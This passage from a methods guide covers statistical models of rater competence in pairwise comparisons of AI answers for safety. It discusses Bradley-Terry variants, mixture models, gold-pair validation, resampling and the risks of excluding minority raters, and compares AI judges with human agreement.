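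The analyst can also check whether raters with low estimated competence agree with one another. Careless raters make independent errors, so they agree more with good raters than with other careless ones. Dissenters who share a standard of harm agree more with one another than with the other raters. The table gives the average agreement over the three pairs.

| | Agreement with others like them | Agreement with the majority |
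|---|---|---|
| Less discerning raters (β = 0.5) | 67% | 74% |
| Members of the minority | 85% | 65% |

Raters who copy the same chatbot or coordinate their answers will look like dissenters in this test, so the analyst needs to rule out copying and coordination separately.

A third test is to check for patterns in the residuals, the differences between the votes and the model's predictions. For a rater who is merely less discerning, the residuals should average about zero on every kind of pair. In the example, the minority chooses B more often than predicted in both comparisons, by 61 percentage points against A and 25 points against C. On 20 pairs like A and B, a member of the minority would choose the A-type answer only two or three times, while the model predicts about 15.

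Once a pattern appears, someone should read the items, suggest what the raters are responding to, and test the idea on new pairs. Oesterling and colleagues built a simple model of each annotator's labels from 483 concepts that may appear in a text, such as ammunition. It predicted the labels of AI annotators with more than 80% accuracy. An analyst could use a similar model to check whether a rater's residuals depend on which answer has a disclaimer, a hotline number or a dosage. This would complement interviews, because people often cannot report accurately how they made a decision.

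### Models that allow more than one standard

A mixture model gives each group of raters its own item scores and estimates which group each rater belongs to. Expectation-maximization (EM) can fit the model by treating each rater's group as a hidden variable. The E-step estimates the probability that each rater belongs to each group, and the M-step refits each group's scores, weighting each vote by the probability that the rater who cast it belongs to that group.

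In the example, each vote for B over A multiplies the odds that a rater belongs to the minority by 7.4. Starting from a 30% chance, one such vote raises the probability to 76% and two raise it to 96%. A vote between A and C is much less informative because both groups prefer A. This calculation assumes the scores are known. In practice, the minority's scores would be estimated from only three raters' votes, so their standard errors would be about 1.8 times as large as if all ten raters shared one scale.

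A mixture model can also group all the raters who click at random and give that group's items equal scores, so that carelessness looks like a standard of harm. Allowing competence to vary within each group reduces this risk. The analyst should add a group only if it improves predictions of votes held out from the fitting, since extra groups always improve the fit to the votes that were used.

**A score for each kind of harm.** People may not fall into neat groups. The alternative is to give each item several scores and each rater a weight for each one. With a score *h* for freedom from direct harm and a score *l* for honesty about the AI's limits, the model is

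log-odds = *w*₁(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ) + *w*₂(*l*ᵢ − *l*ⱼ)

The majority in the example has weights of 1 and 0, and the minority has weights of 0 and 1. A rater whose weights are both ½ would score the answers 1, 1 and −2, so would have no preference between A and B. A mixture of the two groups cannot represent this rater.

Overall verdicts alone cannot determine what the two scores mean, because different combinations of scores and weights give identical predictions. Asking a separate question about each kind of harm is better, but raters may not distinguish between the questions. The psychiatrists' ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so a single question might have worked as well. Raters also have concerns that the questions leave out. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments from the image raters in the study by Rastogi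 and colleagues. Many raters judged images on grounds that the safety categories did not cover, including distorted faces and a poor match with the prompt. Researchers can discover such concerns by including a comment box in a pilot study, before they settle the questions for the main study.

**A bias for or against a type of item.** Raters sometimes share most of a standard but differ over one visible feature. *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues, 2024) presents BARP, a method that adds a rater-specific number, θ, to the score of every item of a certain type, like the refusal term described earlier. If the type is "answers that state the AI's limits", a θ of 4 changes the majority's scores for A, B and C to 2, 4 and −2. The model then correctly predicts that the minority chooses A over B 12% of the time, but its estimate of their preference for A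 over C is somewhat too high.

In simulations by Ferrara and colleagues, BARP accurately recovered the biases of individual raters. When some raters were strongly biased in each direction, Crowd-BT and FactorBT wrongly treated some of them as hostile. However, BARP requires the analyst to name the relevant types of item in advance. Calling θ a bias also assumes that the shared scores are right, but a rater who prefers clear disclaimers may be applying a defensible standard of safety.

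A hierarchical model gives each rater their own parameters but pulls them towards common values. Lamparth and colleagues used one for their dataset of psychiatric decisions because they assumed most differences between clinicians were legitimate. They kept questions on which the experts disagreed and restricted each expert's sensitivity to between 0.5 and 2, so that the model could not treat anyone's votes as random.

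But this model uses the same item scores for every expert, so clinicians can differ in how sharply they separate the options but not in the order they prefer. In the two-standards example, the model would still have to assign the minority a low sensitivity. Lamparth and colleagues also leave the individual parameters out of the final preference probabilities, which therefore describe one common ranking.

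To represent different orders, the model must let the scores themselves vary:

score of item *i* for rater *s* = *r*ᵢ + *u*ₛᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the common score and *u*ₛᵢ is the rater's personal departure from it, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. If τ is 0, all raters share one scale. A large τ means they have lasting differences of opinion, which the analyst can report as a finding. To separate τ from ordinary inconsistency, a study should have the same raters judge the same items several times, with each item paired with a different one each time.

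## Testing the estimates against outside evidence

A rater's fitted competence measures how closely the rater follows the fitted ranking, so we cannot confirm it using the votes that produced that ranking. We can confirm it using gold pairs, because they add outside evidence about which answers are safer. Other checks test whether a rater is consistent, whether the model describes the votes, and how precise the estimates are.

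### Accuracy on gold pairs

The analyst keeps some gold pairs out of the fitting and compares each rater's accuracy on them with the accuracy the model predicts. If raters with higher predicted accuracy also tend to be more accurate on these pairs, the competence estimates reflect both conformity with other raters and some ability to judge safety.

Good competence estimates may correlate only modestly with raters' accuracy on gold pairs, because accuracy measured on a few pairs is noisy. Suppose raters' true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 gold pairs per rater, even perfect estimates would correlate with the measured accuracies at only about 0.76. With 100 pairs, the correlation would rise to 0.93.

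Few studies can have each rater judge 100 gold pairs, but analysts can pool answers across raters. If 60 raters judge 20 gold pairs each, the analyst can sort the raters into thirds by fitted competence and compare the thirds' average accuracy. Each third supplies 400 answers, so its average has a standard error of only 2 to 3 percentage points.

Gold pairs test only the kinds of mistakes their makers thought of. A rater may spot every planted dosage error and still miss an unfamiliar hazard. Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on close pairs.

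### Consistency on repeated pairs

Repeats put a ceiling on a rater's accuracy. On a pair where the rater chooses correctly with probability *p*, they give the same verdict twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If a rater repeats their verdict on a share C of pairs, and C is at least one half, then

highest possible accuracy = ½ (1 + √(2C − 1))

This holds even when *p* varies from pair to pair, as long as the two answers to each pair are independent. A rater who repeats 80% of verdicts can be right at most 89% of the time on such pairs, and one who repeats 60% can be right at most 72% of the time. There is no useful lower limit on accuracy, because a rater who is right only 11% of the time also repeats 80% of verdicts. If raters remember their first answers, C will be too high, and so will the upper limit on accuracy.

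### Prediction of held-out votes

The analyst can also hide a tenth of each rater's votes, fit the model to the rest, and check the probabilities it assigns to the hidden votes. Comparing these probabilities across several models shows which one best describes how the raters vote.

This comparison should use the average logarithm of the probability each model gives to the votes, because the percentage of votes predicted correctly can be the same for both models. Suppose half the raters are careful and half click at random, on pairs whose scores differ by 2. A plain Bradley-Terry model gives the higher-scoring item a 69% chance with every rater, while a competence model gives it 88% with the careful raters and 50% with the others. Neither model ever favors the lower-scoring item, so both predict 69% of votes correctly. The average log probability is −0.62 for the plain model and −0.53 for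 the competence model, compared with −0.69 for tossing a coin.

Hiding all the votes on some pairs is a harder test, because the model must predict comparisons that no rater in the remaining data has made. But neither version of the test can detect a mistake that most raters share.

### Simulated raters with known competence

A simulation shows whether the study's design could reveal raters' competence. The analyst keeps the real assignment of pairs to raters, chooses a true score for each item and a true competence for each rater, simulates votes from these values, and checks whether the fitting program recovers them. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, increasing the number of comparisons tenfold cut the average squared error to about a tenth for both the scores and the logarithm of β.

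Jin and colleagues used simulations to find out when modelling competence helps. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They split their nine raters into a group of three and a group of six.

| Raters | Plain Bradley-Terry | HBTL |
|---|---|---|
| All nine with β = 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Three with β = 10, six with β = 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
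| The same, but with a third of each group reversed | 0.61 | 0.97 |

An average can hide occasional failures, so an analyst should also look at the worst runs. With a quarter as many votes, a third of raters reversed, and a β of 5 in the better group, HBTL's tau averaged 0.71 across 100 runs, but its standard deviation was 0.38, compared with 0.05 when no rater was reversed. Some runs must have gone badly wrong, probably by ending with the ranking upside down.

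These simulations generated votes from the same kind of model that the researchers then fitted, so they show how well the method works when its assumptions hold. Simulations that break the assumptions are also worth running, for example ones in which some raters have lapses or apply a different standard of harm.

### Resampling whole raters

Votes by the same rater reflect that rater's habits, so 500 votes from ten people are weaker evidence than 500 votes from 500 people. To account for this, the analyst draws a new panel at random from the original raters, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps all of each drawn rater's votes, refits the model, and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each score or rank gives its interval.

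Suppose ten raters each compare models A and B on 50 prompts. They choose A 60% of the time on average, but the rate varies between raters with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Treating the 500 votes as independent gives a 95% interval of 56% to 64%. Allowing for differences between raters widens the interval to roughly 50% to 70%, so another panel might have shown no preference.

This method is unreliable with only a handful of raters. It also ignores uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which the analyst can estimate by resampling the prompts separately. To get an interval for one person's competence, the analyst should resample that person's own votes. A stable ranking can still be wrong, as it would be if a program always listed the items alphabetically.

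### What modelling competence gains

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* resampled raters up to 10,000 times to see how often each method picked the top item in a reference ranking. BBQ's advantage over a plain Bayesian Bradley-Terry model was largest with an unscreened crowd.

| Raters | Best item found, plain model | Best item found, BBQ | Kendall's tau, plain model | Kendall's tau, BBQ |
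|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 unscreened raters, compressed images | 24% | 61% | 0.837 | 0.843 |
| 50 screened raters, same task | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| 40 raters, another image study | 57% | 77% | 0.911 | 0.927 |
| Five raters, probably researchers | 100% | 100% | 0.946 | 0.936 |
| HUMAINE chatbot users | 97.4% | 98.5% | 0.902 | 0.903 |

With the unscreened crowd, BBQ improved the top of the ranking but hardly changed the rest. The study compared 28 image compression methods, which form 378 pairs, so the rise in tau means about one more pair was in the right order. The gain matters if a developer wants to identify the best model, but not if they want the overall order.

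Screening raters helped more than modelling their reliability with BBQ. The screened raters had passed tests of their eyesight and displays and had practised the task. With their votes, the plain model found the best item 98.9% of the time, far more often than BBQ did with a similar number of votes from unscreened raters.

A stronger prior on the item scores can also produce much of the gain without modelling raters. When the researchers combined the screened and unscreened votes, the plain model found the best item about 77% of the time with its usual prior and at least 99.5% of the time with a much stronger one. BBQ found it about 99% of the time. The stronger prior lowered tau from 0.924 to about 0.905. In the study with 40 raters, the stronger prior raised the plain model's success rate to about 72%, below BBQ's 77%. The researchers did not try the stronger prior on the unscreened raters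 alone, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 24% to 61% depends on modelling rater competence.

The reference rankings vary in quality. The reference for the screened and unscreened crowds was the official leaderboard of an image compression contest, which came from other people's comparisons. The reference for the 40 raters and the five probable researchers was a ranking fitted to the full dataset, so those rows measure stability rather than accuracy. The paper discloses that Mabyduck, which employed Aczel and Theis, paid to collect the screened and unscreened votes and has a commercial interest in the results.

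Shejole and colleagues had a better standard of comparison, because their datasets include people's real ages and the official reading levels of texts. On face ages, BoRaEM raised tau from the plain model's 0.575 to 0.580, and the share of pairs in the right order from 79.0% to 79.2%. On reading passages, it raised tau from 0.341 to 0.370, and the share of pairs in the right order from 68.0% to 69.6%, but Crowd-BT had a higher tau, at 0.378. The small gain on faces is not surprising, because the dataset's creators had already removed careless workers. The gains were larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers.

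Real ages are a fair standard for comparing methods, but they understate how well the raters did, since some people look younger than they are. Using recorded accidents as the standard in safety studies would cause a similar problem, because a dangerous answer does not always lead to harm.

It is unclear which competence model is best. Jin and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on the reading passages, but Shejole and colleagues found that Crowd-BT did better there. The latter used a version of the data with 11,763 of the original 12,728 comparisons, and the methods perform so similarly that small differences in data or settings could easily change their order.

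Neither BBQ's study nor BoRaEM's tested safety judgments as such, and the BBQ paper reports no separate result for HUMAINE's safety question.

Human votes can serve as the outside evidence when the judges are AIs. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots from the verdicts of ten AI judges and compared the ranking with one from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 with the plain model and 0.996 with the judge-aware one. Swapping three pairs of neighbouring chatbots would cause at least as much disagreement as remained with the judge-aware model. Their test with six weaker and two stronger judges is less convincing. The judge-aware model raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference ranking came from the same model fitted to the full data, which gave it an advantage.

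### Whether the competence figures are right

A better ranking does not prove that each rater's competence estimate is right. The BBQ paper's main evidence for its estimates is that raters' *q* values correlate with their agreement with the final ranking. This evidence is partly circular, as explained earlier. It is also hard to interpret because *q* is meant to correct agreement for the difficulty of the pairs, so *q* and agreement should differ if the correction works.

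A fairer test would estimate *q* from half of a rater's votes, then measure how well the other half agree with a ranking fitted without that rater. This would show whether conformity is a stable trait of the rater, but not whether the majority is right.

Qian and colleagues provide stronger evidence, although it concerns AI judges. They compared BT-σ's reliability estimate for each judge with how well that judge's ranking of texts matched human ratings, which BT-σ did not use. The correlation was 0.72 for summaries and 0.67 for dialogue. These figures are imprecise because there were only eight judges. A standard 95% confidence interval around the 0.72 runs from 0.03 to 0.95.

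The estimates followed judges' consistency more closely than their accuracy. They correlated with how rarely a judge's preferences formed loops, at 0.90 for summaries and 0.93 for dialogue. This is expected, because the model gives higher estimates to judges whose preferences fit a single scale. A consistent but mistaken judge could therefore get a high estimate.

Weighting judges by their estimated reliability brought modest gains. When Qian and colleagues reduced the judges' probabilities to plain votes, which is what most human studies collect, the weighting raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.47 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.57 to 0.60 for dialogue. With full probabilities, the weighted panel of eight reached 0.505 on summaries, while the best single judge reached 0.504. Using a small set of human ratings to identify that judge would have worked about as well as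 weighting all eight.

Estimates at the limit of their range are especially suspect. Chen and colleagues found that Crowd-BT rated about half of the workers in the reading-difficulty study as perfect. The workers averaged only 20 comparisons each, too few to support that conclusion. For example, a worker might have a true η of 0.9 and judge 20 pairs on which a perfect rater would pick the higher-scoring text 75% of the time. With the scores fixed and no prior, that worker has a 42% chance of getting an estimated η of 1.

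### When more data make intervals worse

A competence model can also affect the stated uncertainty of the scores. Xu and colleagues simulated panels of 5 to 20 judges with different β values, generated 500 datasets for each setting, and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained an item's true score. The judge-aware model's intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model's intervals contained it less often, and their coverage worsened as the number of comparisons grew.

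This happens because more data make an interval narrower but do not correct a wrong model. Suppose half the raters have a β of 2, half have a β of 0.5, and the true gap between two items is 2. The first group picks the better item 98% of the time and the second group 73%, for an average of 86%. The ordinary model converts 86% into a gap of 1.79, and its interval shrinks around that value with more data.

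| Comparisons of the two items | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 4,000 | Under 1% |

In this example, the ordinary model still puts the better item first almost every time, so Xu and colleagues' description of such results as "more confidently wrong" applies only to the size of the gap. The model is more likely to get the order wrong when weak raters are concentrated on particular items. The simulation also favoured the judge-aware model, because it used that model to generate the votes and gave each judge an equal chance of receiving any pair.

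The interval test in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* is less informative. It simulated two equally good items and counted how often their 99% intervals failed to overlap, which would wrongly suggest a difference. This happened in slightly under 1% of trials with BBQ and Crowd-BT, and in about 0.1% with the plain Bayesian model. But when two items are equally good, every rater chooses at random, whatever their competence, so the test can't show whether the intervals are right when raters differ.

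### Why accuracy requires gold labels

Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that reliability statistics computed without gold labels cannot isolate a judge's accuracy. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points that the answer might contain. Zhu chose which points each answer included, so the correct verdicts were known. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked the answers and gave usable verdicts for 180.

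Zhu calculated the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of how consistently the points on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. It was 0.522 for the AI's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the AI got 4.7% of the points wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the AI's verdicts with the correct ones showed an error pattern that the coefficient could not, since the AI accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

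Zhu studied one judge with one set of instructions, so the data contained no differences between judges. When a pairwise study has several raters, competence models use the differences between them to compare raters, but only relative to the fitted ranking. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

Zhu recommends calculating every reliability statistic on the gold answers as well, to see what value a perfect judge would get. In a pairwise study, the analyst can do this by keeping the fitted scores fixed and estimating the competence of a hypothetical rater who answers every gold pair correctly. In the earlier example, nine generalists missed a hazard on 20 of 50 pairs. If they were right on the other 30, a perfect rater would agree with them 60% of the time and get a *q* of 0.25. Real raters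 who score higher than that are judging by something other than safety.

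## Deciding what to do with the estimates

A study's managers can respond to a low competence estimate by giving the rater's votes less weight, removing the rater, retraining them or paying them differently. These responses need different amounts of evidence, because giving a careful rater slightly too little weight does much less harm than removing them.

### Weighting and cut-offs

Suppose a study keeps only raters who get at least 70% of 20 gold pairs right. A rater with a true accuracy of 75% will fail this test 21% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 60% will pass it 25% of the time. When both happen, the study discards all the more accurate rater's votes and counts the less accurate rater's in full.

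Weighting makes smaller mistakes. If raters err independently and each has the same accuracy *a* on every pair, the best weight for a vote is

weight = log(*a* / (1 − *a*))

The weight is 1.39 at 80% accuracy, 0.41 at 60% and 0 at 50%, so one vote from an 80% rater outweighs three from 60% raters. A rater with a true accuracy of 75% should get a weight of 1.10. If they get only 13 of 20 gold pairs right, the formula gives them 0.62, which is still more than half the correct weight. The competence models already weight votes as they fit the scores, so an analyst who uses one should not weight the votes by competence again.

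*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared weighting judges with selecting them, on panels of 38 to 174 AI judges. A judge that is right on *c* of *n* labelled comparisons gets a weight of log((*c* + 1) / (*n* − *c* + 1)). Adding 1 to each count shrinks the weight when there are few labels, so 2 right out of 3 gives 0.41 and 200 out of 300 gives 0.69. This only partly prevents too much weight on a judge with few labels, because 3 out of 3 still gives 1.39, the same weight as a judge shown over many labels to be right 80% of the time. A further step, calibration, adjusts the panel's probabilities so that verdicts given a 90% chance of being right are right about 90% of the time.

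After calibration, keeping all the judges gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks than keeping only the five most accurate. Selecting five raised the average log loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, by 19% to 123%. The absolute differences were small. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the typical probability given to the right answer was 99.4% with all the judges and 98.7% with five. Without calibration, dropping weak judges sometimes improved the panel's accuracy. Li used half of each benchmark's labels for fitting, and few safety studies have that many gold pairs.

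Li's more general theoretical argument is that an extra judge can never make the best possible forecast worse on average if the analyst knows every judge's accuracy. This holds even for a judge that is right only 30% of the time, because its weight of −0.85 reverses its votes. In practice, however, the analyst has to estimate the accuracies, and very noisy weights can do worse than equal weights. Weighting is a sensible default for human raters who have made enough comparisons. For raters who have made only a few, the analyst should pull the weights strongly towards a common value.

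### When to exclude a rater

A cut-off works well when the test separates two groups by a wide margin. On 20 very easy gold pairs, a random clicker gets 14 or fewer right 98% of the time, while a rater with 95% accuracy does so about once in 3,000 tests. Removing random clickers improves a plain Bradley-Terry ranking. A competence model already gives their votes almost no weight, so the main benefit of removing them there is to stop paying them.

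Exclusion is also right when the model would give a rater the wrong weight. Raters who copy a chatbot look more competent than they are, so weighting would increase their influence. Several accounts run by one person should count as one rater at most. If someone votes carefully at first and then clicks at random, the analyst can keep the earlier votes and remove the later ones.

In all these cases, the evidence is about what the rater did. Disagreement with the consensus is a reason to investigate, but not enough to justify removal.

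### How exclusion can silence a minority

In the earlier example of two standards of harm, a rule that drops anyone with less than half the typical β would remove all three raters who cared most about honesty, leaving nobody who prefers answer B. The data would look cleaner only because those raters were gone, with the average agreement between two raters rising from 76% to 85% and answer A's share of the votes against B rising from 65% to 88%.

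Removing raters repeatedly makes this worse, because each removal moves the fitted scores closer to the majority's view and makes the next most unusual rater look less competent than before. The analyst should set the removal rule in advance, check whether the raters it flags agree with one another or share a specialty before removing any of them, and apply the rule only once.

A study's managers should keep the votes of every rater they remove and record each removal. The record should include the rule used, whether the managers chose it before seeing the results, and the evidence, such as "9 of 20 easy gold pairs correct". It should also include the rater's specialty, the number of votes removed, who made the decision and any explanation the rater offered. Someone can then check whether most of the removed raters came from one profession or region, and refit the ranking with their votes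 restored.

### Retraining

Retraining helps if the rater misread the task or lacks information they could learn. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, provide evidence on how often this is the case. They had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. From transcripts of the discussions, they attributed the disagreements to these causes:

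| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different priorities, such as importance against novelty | 21% |
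| Other | 19% |

Clearer materials or better information could resolve the first four causes, which make up 37% of the total. Another 44% came from differences in expectations or priorities. Training could remove those differences only by telling the researchers what to think.

The evidence that discussion improved the scores is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Baig and colleagues report that agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 53% to 68%, but the 53% covers all judgments and the 68% covers only those made with strong confidence. Agreement on strong-confidence judgments rose from 59% to 68%, a difference of about one standard error, while agreement across all judgments fell from 53% to 49%.

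Retraining can also appear to work when it does nothing. Suppose raters' true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and managers retrain those who scored 60% on 20 gold pairs. Some of those raters were unlucky, so the group would average about 69% on a fresh test even without retraining. To measure the effect of retraining, managers can retrain a random half of the group and compare the two halves on new gold pairs. The model should then treat each retrained rater as a new rater, because their old β may no longer apply.

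### Pay

Paying raters by their fitted competence rewards them for predicting the majority. A virologist who spots a hazard nobody else noticed would earn more by ignoring it. A bonus for accuracy on hidden gold pairs avoids this problem but depends heavily on chance. If the bonus requires 18 right out of 20, a rater with 90% accuracy misses it 32% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy earns it 21% of the time. Pooling results over several sessions would make the bonus fairer. Base pay should cover the time careful reading takes, since a low rate per comparison encourages rushing.

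### How many crowd raters equal one expert

In the sensitivity model, one vote provides β²*p*(1 − *p*) of information about the gap between two items, where *p* is the rater's chance of choosing the higher-scoring one. On very close pairs, *p* is about ½ for everyone, so each vote provides about β²/4. That is 0.25 for an expert with a β of 1 and 0.0625 for a crowd rater with a β of 0.5, so four independent crowd votes provide as much information as one expert vote. If the crowd's β were 0.25, it would take 16.

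The guessing model gives the same rate for very close pairs, with *q* in place of β, but the two models give different rates for wider gaps. The table shows how many crowd raters provide as much information about the size of the gap as one expert whose β or *q* is 1.

| Score gap | Crowd raters with β = 0.5 | Crowd raters with *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
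| 4 | 0.7 | 43 |

At a gap of 4, the expert chooses the better item 98% of the time, so their votes show little about how wide the gap is. Crowd raters with low sensitivity still sometimes choose the worse item, and how often they do so indicates the size of the gap. Crowd raters who guess on half their comparisons add noise that obscures it. A manager should find out why the crowd makes errors before using it to replace experts. On close pairs, the crowd is the cheaper source of information if a crowd comparison costs less than a quarter as much as an expert comparison.

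This exchange rate assumes that crowd raters make independent errors. If the errors of any two raters on a pair have a correlation of ρ, then *n* raters are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, 40 crowd raters are worth about eight, or two experts instead of ten. Even an unlimited crowd would be worth only ten independent raters, or two and a half experts. Experts with the same training may share errors too.

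When a study ranks models over many prompts, shared errors partly cancel out if they favour different models on different prompts, but not if they come from a shared liking for one model's polished style. A larger crowd also will not detect a drug interaction that none of its members knows about, because the crowd's β on that pair is zero, or negative if the dangerous answer reads better. Experts should judge the pairs that need specialist knowledge, and experts and the crowd should both judge a common set so that the analyst can estimate the exchange rate between them instead of assuming it.

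### Human agreement as a yardstick for AI

Developers often compare an AI judge's performance with how often people agree with each other. TASTE does this when the task is to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, which has no independent answer key.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss and revise their scores. Two proposals could form a benchmark pair if one researcher was highly confident in judging both and scored them at least 2 points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the right answer. Baig and colleagues then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which cut the benchmark from 166 pairs to 92.

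They estimated human agreement with these answers in two ways. Most pairs combine proposals for different questions, so often no other researcher had scored both. The main method therefore takes a random score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer. The proposal with the higher score counts as preferred, even if the two scores came from different people. This gave 77% agreement on 85 pairs, after seven ties were excluded. The other method uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, and it gave 83% agreement on 50 pairs. The main method's figure may be lower partly because some researchers score more strictly than others.

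The standard errors below treat the pairs as independent.

| Measure | Agreement with the answers | Pairs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, main method | 77% | 85 | 4.5 | 69–86% |
| Human, same researcher scored both | 83% | 50 | 5.3 | 73–93% |
| Fable 5, the best AI model in August 2026 | 60% | 92 | 5.1 | 50–70% |

The two human figures are too imprecise to tell apart. The 17-point gap between the main human figure and Fable 5 is about 2.5 standard errors, but the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals. If that overlap halves the effective number of pairs, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors. Human agreement also depends on which pairs are dropped, and other choices gave figures between 70% and 82%.

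The 77% agreement rate comes from pairs that the researchers selected for being clear, and an AI judge could exceed it. If a right answer exists, and two researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement means each is right 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then match the benchmark's answers 87% of the time. The human scores also followed a discussion, whereas each AI model judged alone.

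Fable 5's accuracy differed greatly between types of pair. It matched 69% of the answers on the 74 pairs that combined different questions, which, given its overall figure, implies about 23% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told researchers to focus on other qualities. On the pairs that shared a question, Fable 5 seems to apply a different standard rather than guess.

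Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues describe both as at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks. General ability therefore does not guarantee agreement with these researchers. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score below 40% only about 2% of the time, so a score that low would suggest that the model's standards differ systematically from the researchers'.

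A competence model could not distinguish the researchers' reliability using the 92 answers alone, because only one person answered each pair. Two researchers supplied 65 of the answers and four supplied none. The full dataset is more useful because each researcher scored about 54 proposals, which gives about 54 comparisons within questions before excluding ties. For a researcher with a β of 1, the standard error of β would be about 0.21 if every gap were 2, but 0.56 if every gap were 0.5. Comparing proposals across questions would give 1,431 pairs, but these would still come from only 54 separate judgments.

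The model should use the scores from before the discussions, because partners' revised scores may share errors. It would also need each researcher's specialty and some proposals that the same person scored twice without discussion in between.

### What to report

| Item | What the study should state |
|---|---|
| Model | The formula, how it treats ties and side preferences, and whether a rater can do worse than chance |
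| Normalization | The rules that fix the shift, scale and sign of the scores, and each rater's chance of choosing the better item in a named pair |
| Priors | The priors on scores and competence, the starting values, and how far the estimates move under a more sceptical prior |
| Comparisons per rater | The median and range, and how many of the pairs were close, moderate and very easy |
| Intervals | Intervals for scores, ranks and competence, and whether the resampling kept each rater's votes together |
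| Removals | The number of raters and votes removed, the rule, when the managers chose it, and which groups lost the most raters |
| Sensitivity of the ranking | Which items change places under plain Bradley-Terry, under another competence model, and with the removed votes restored |
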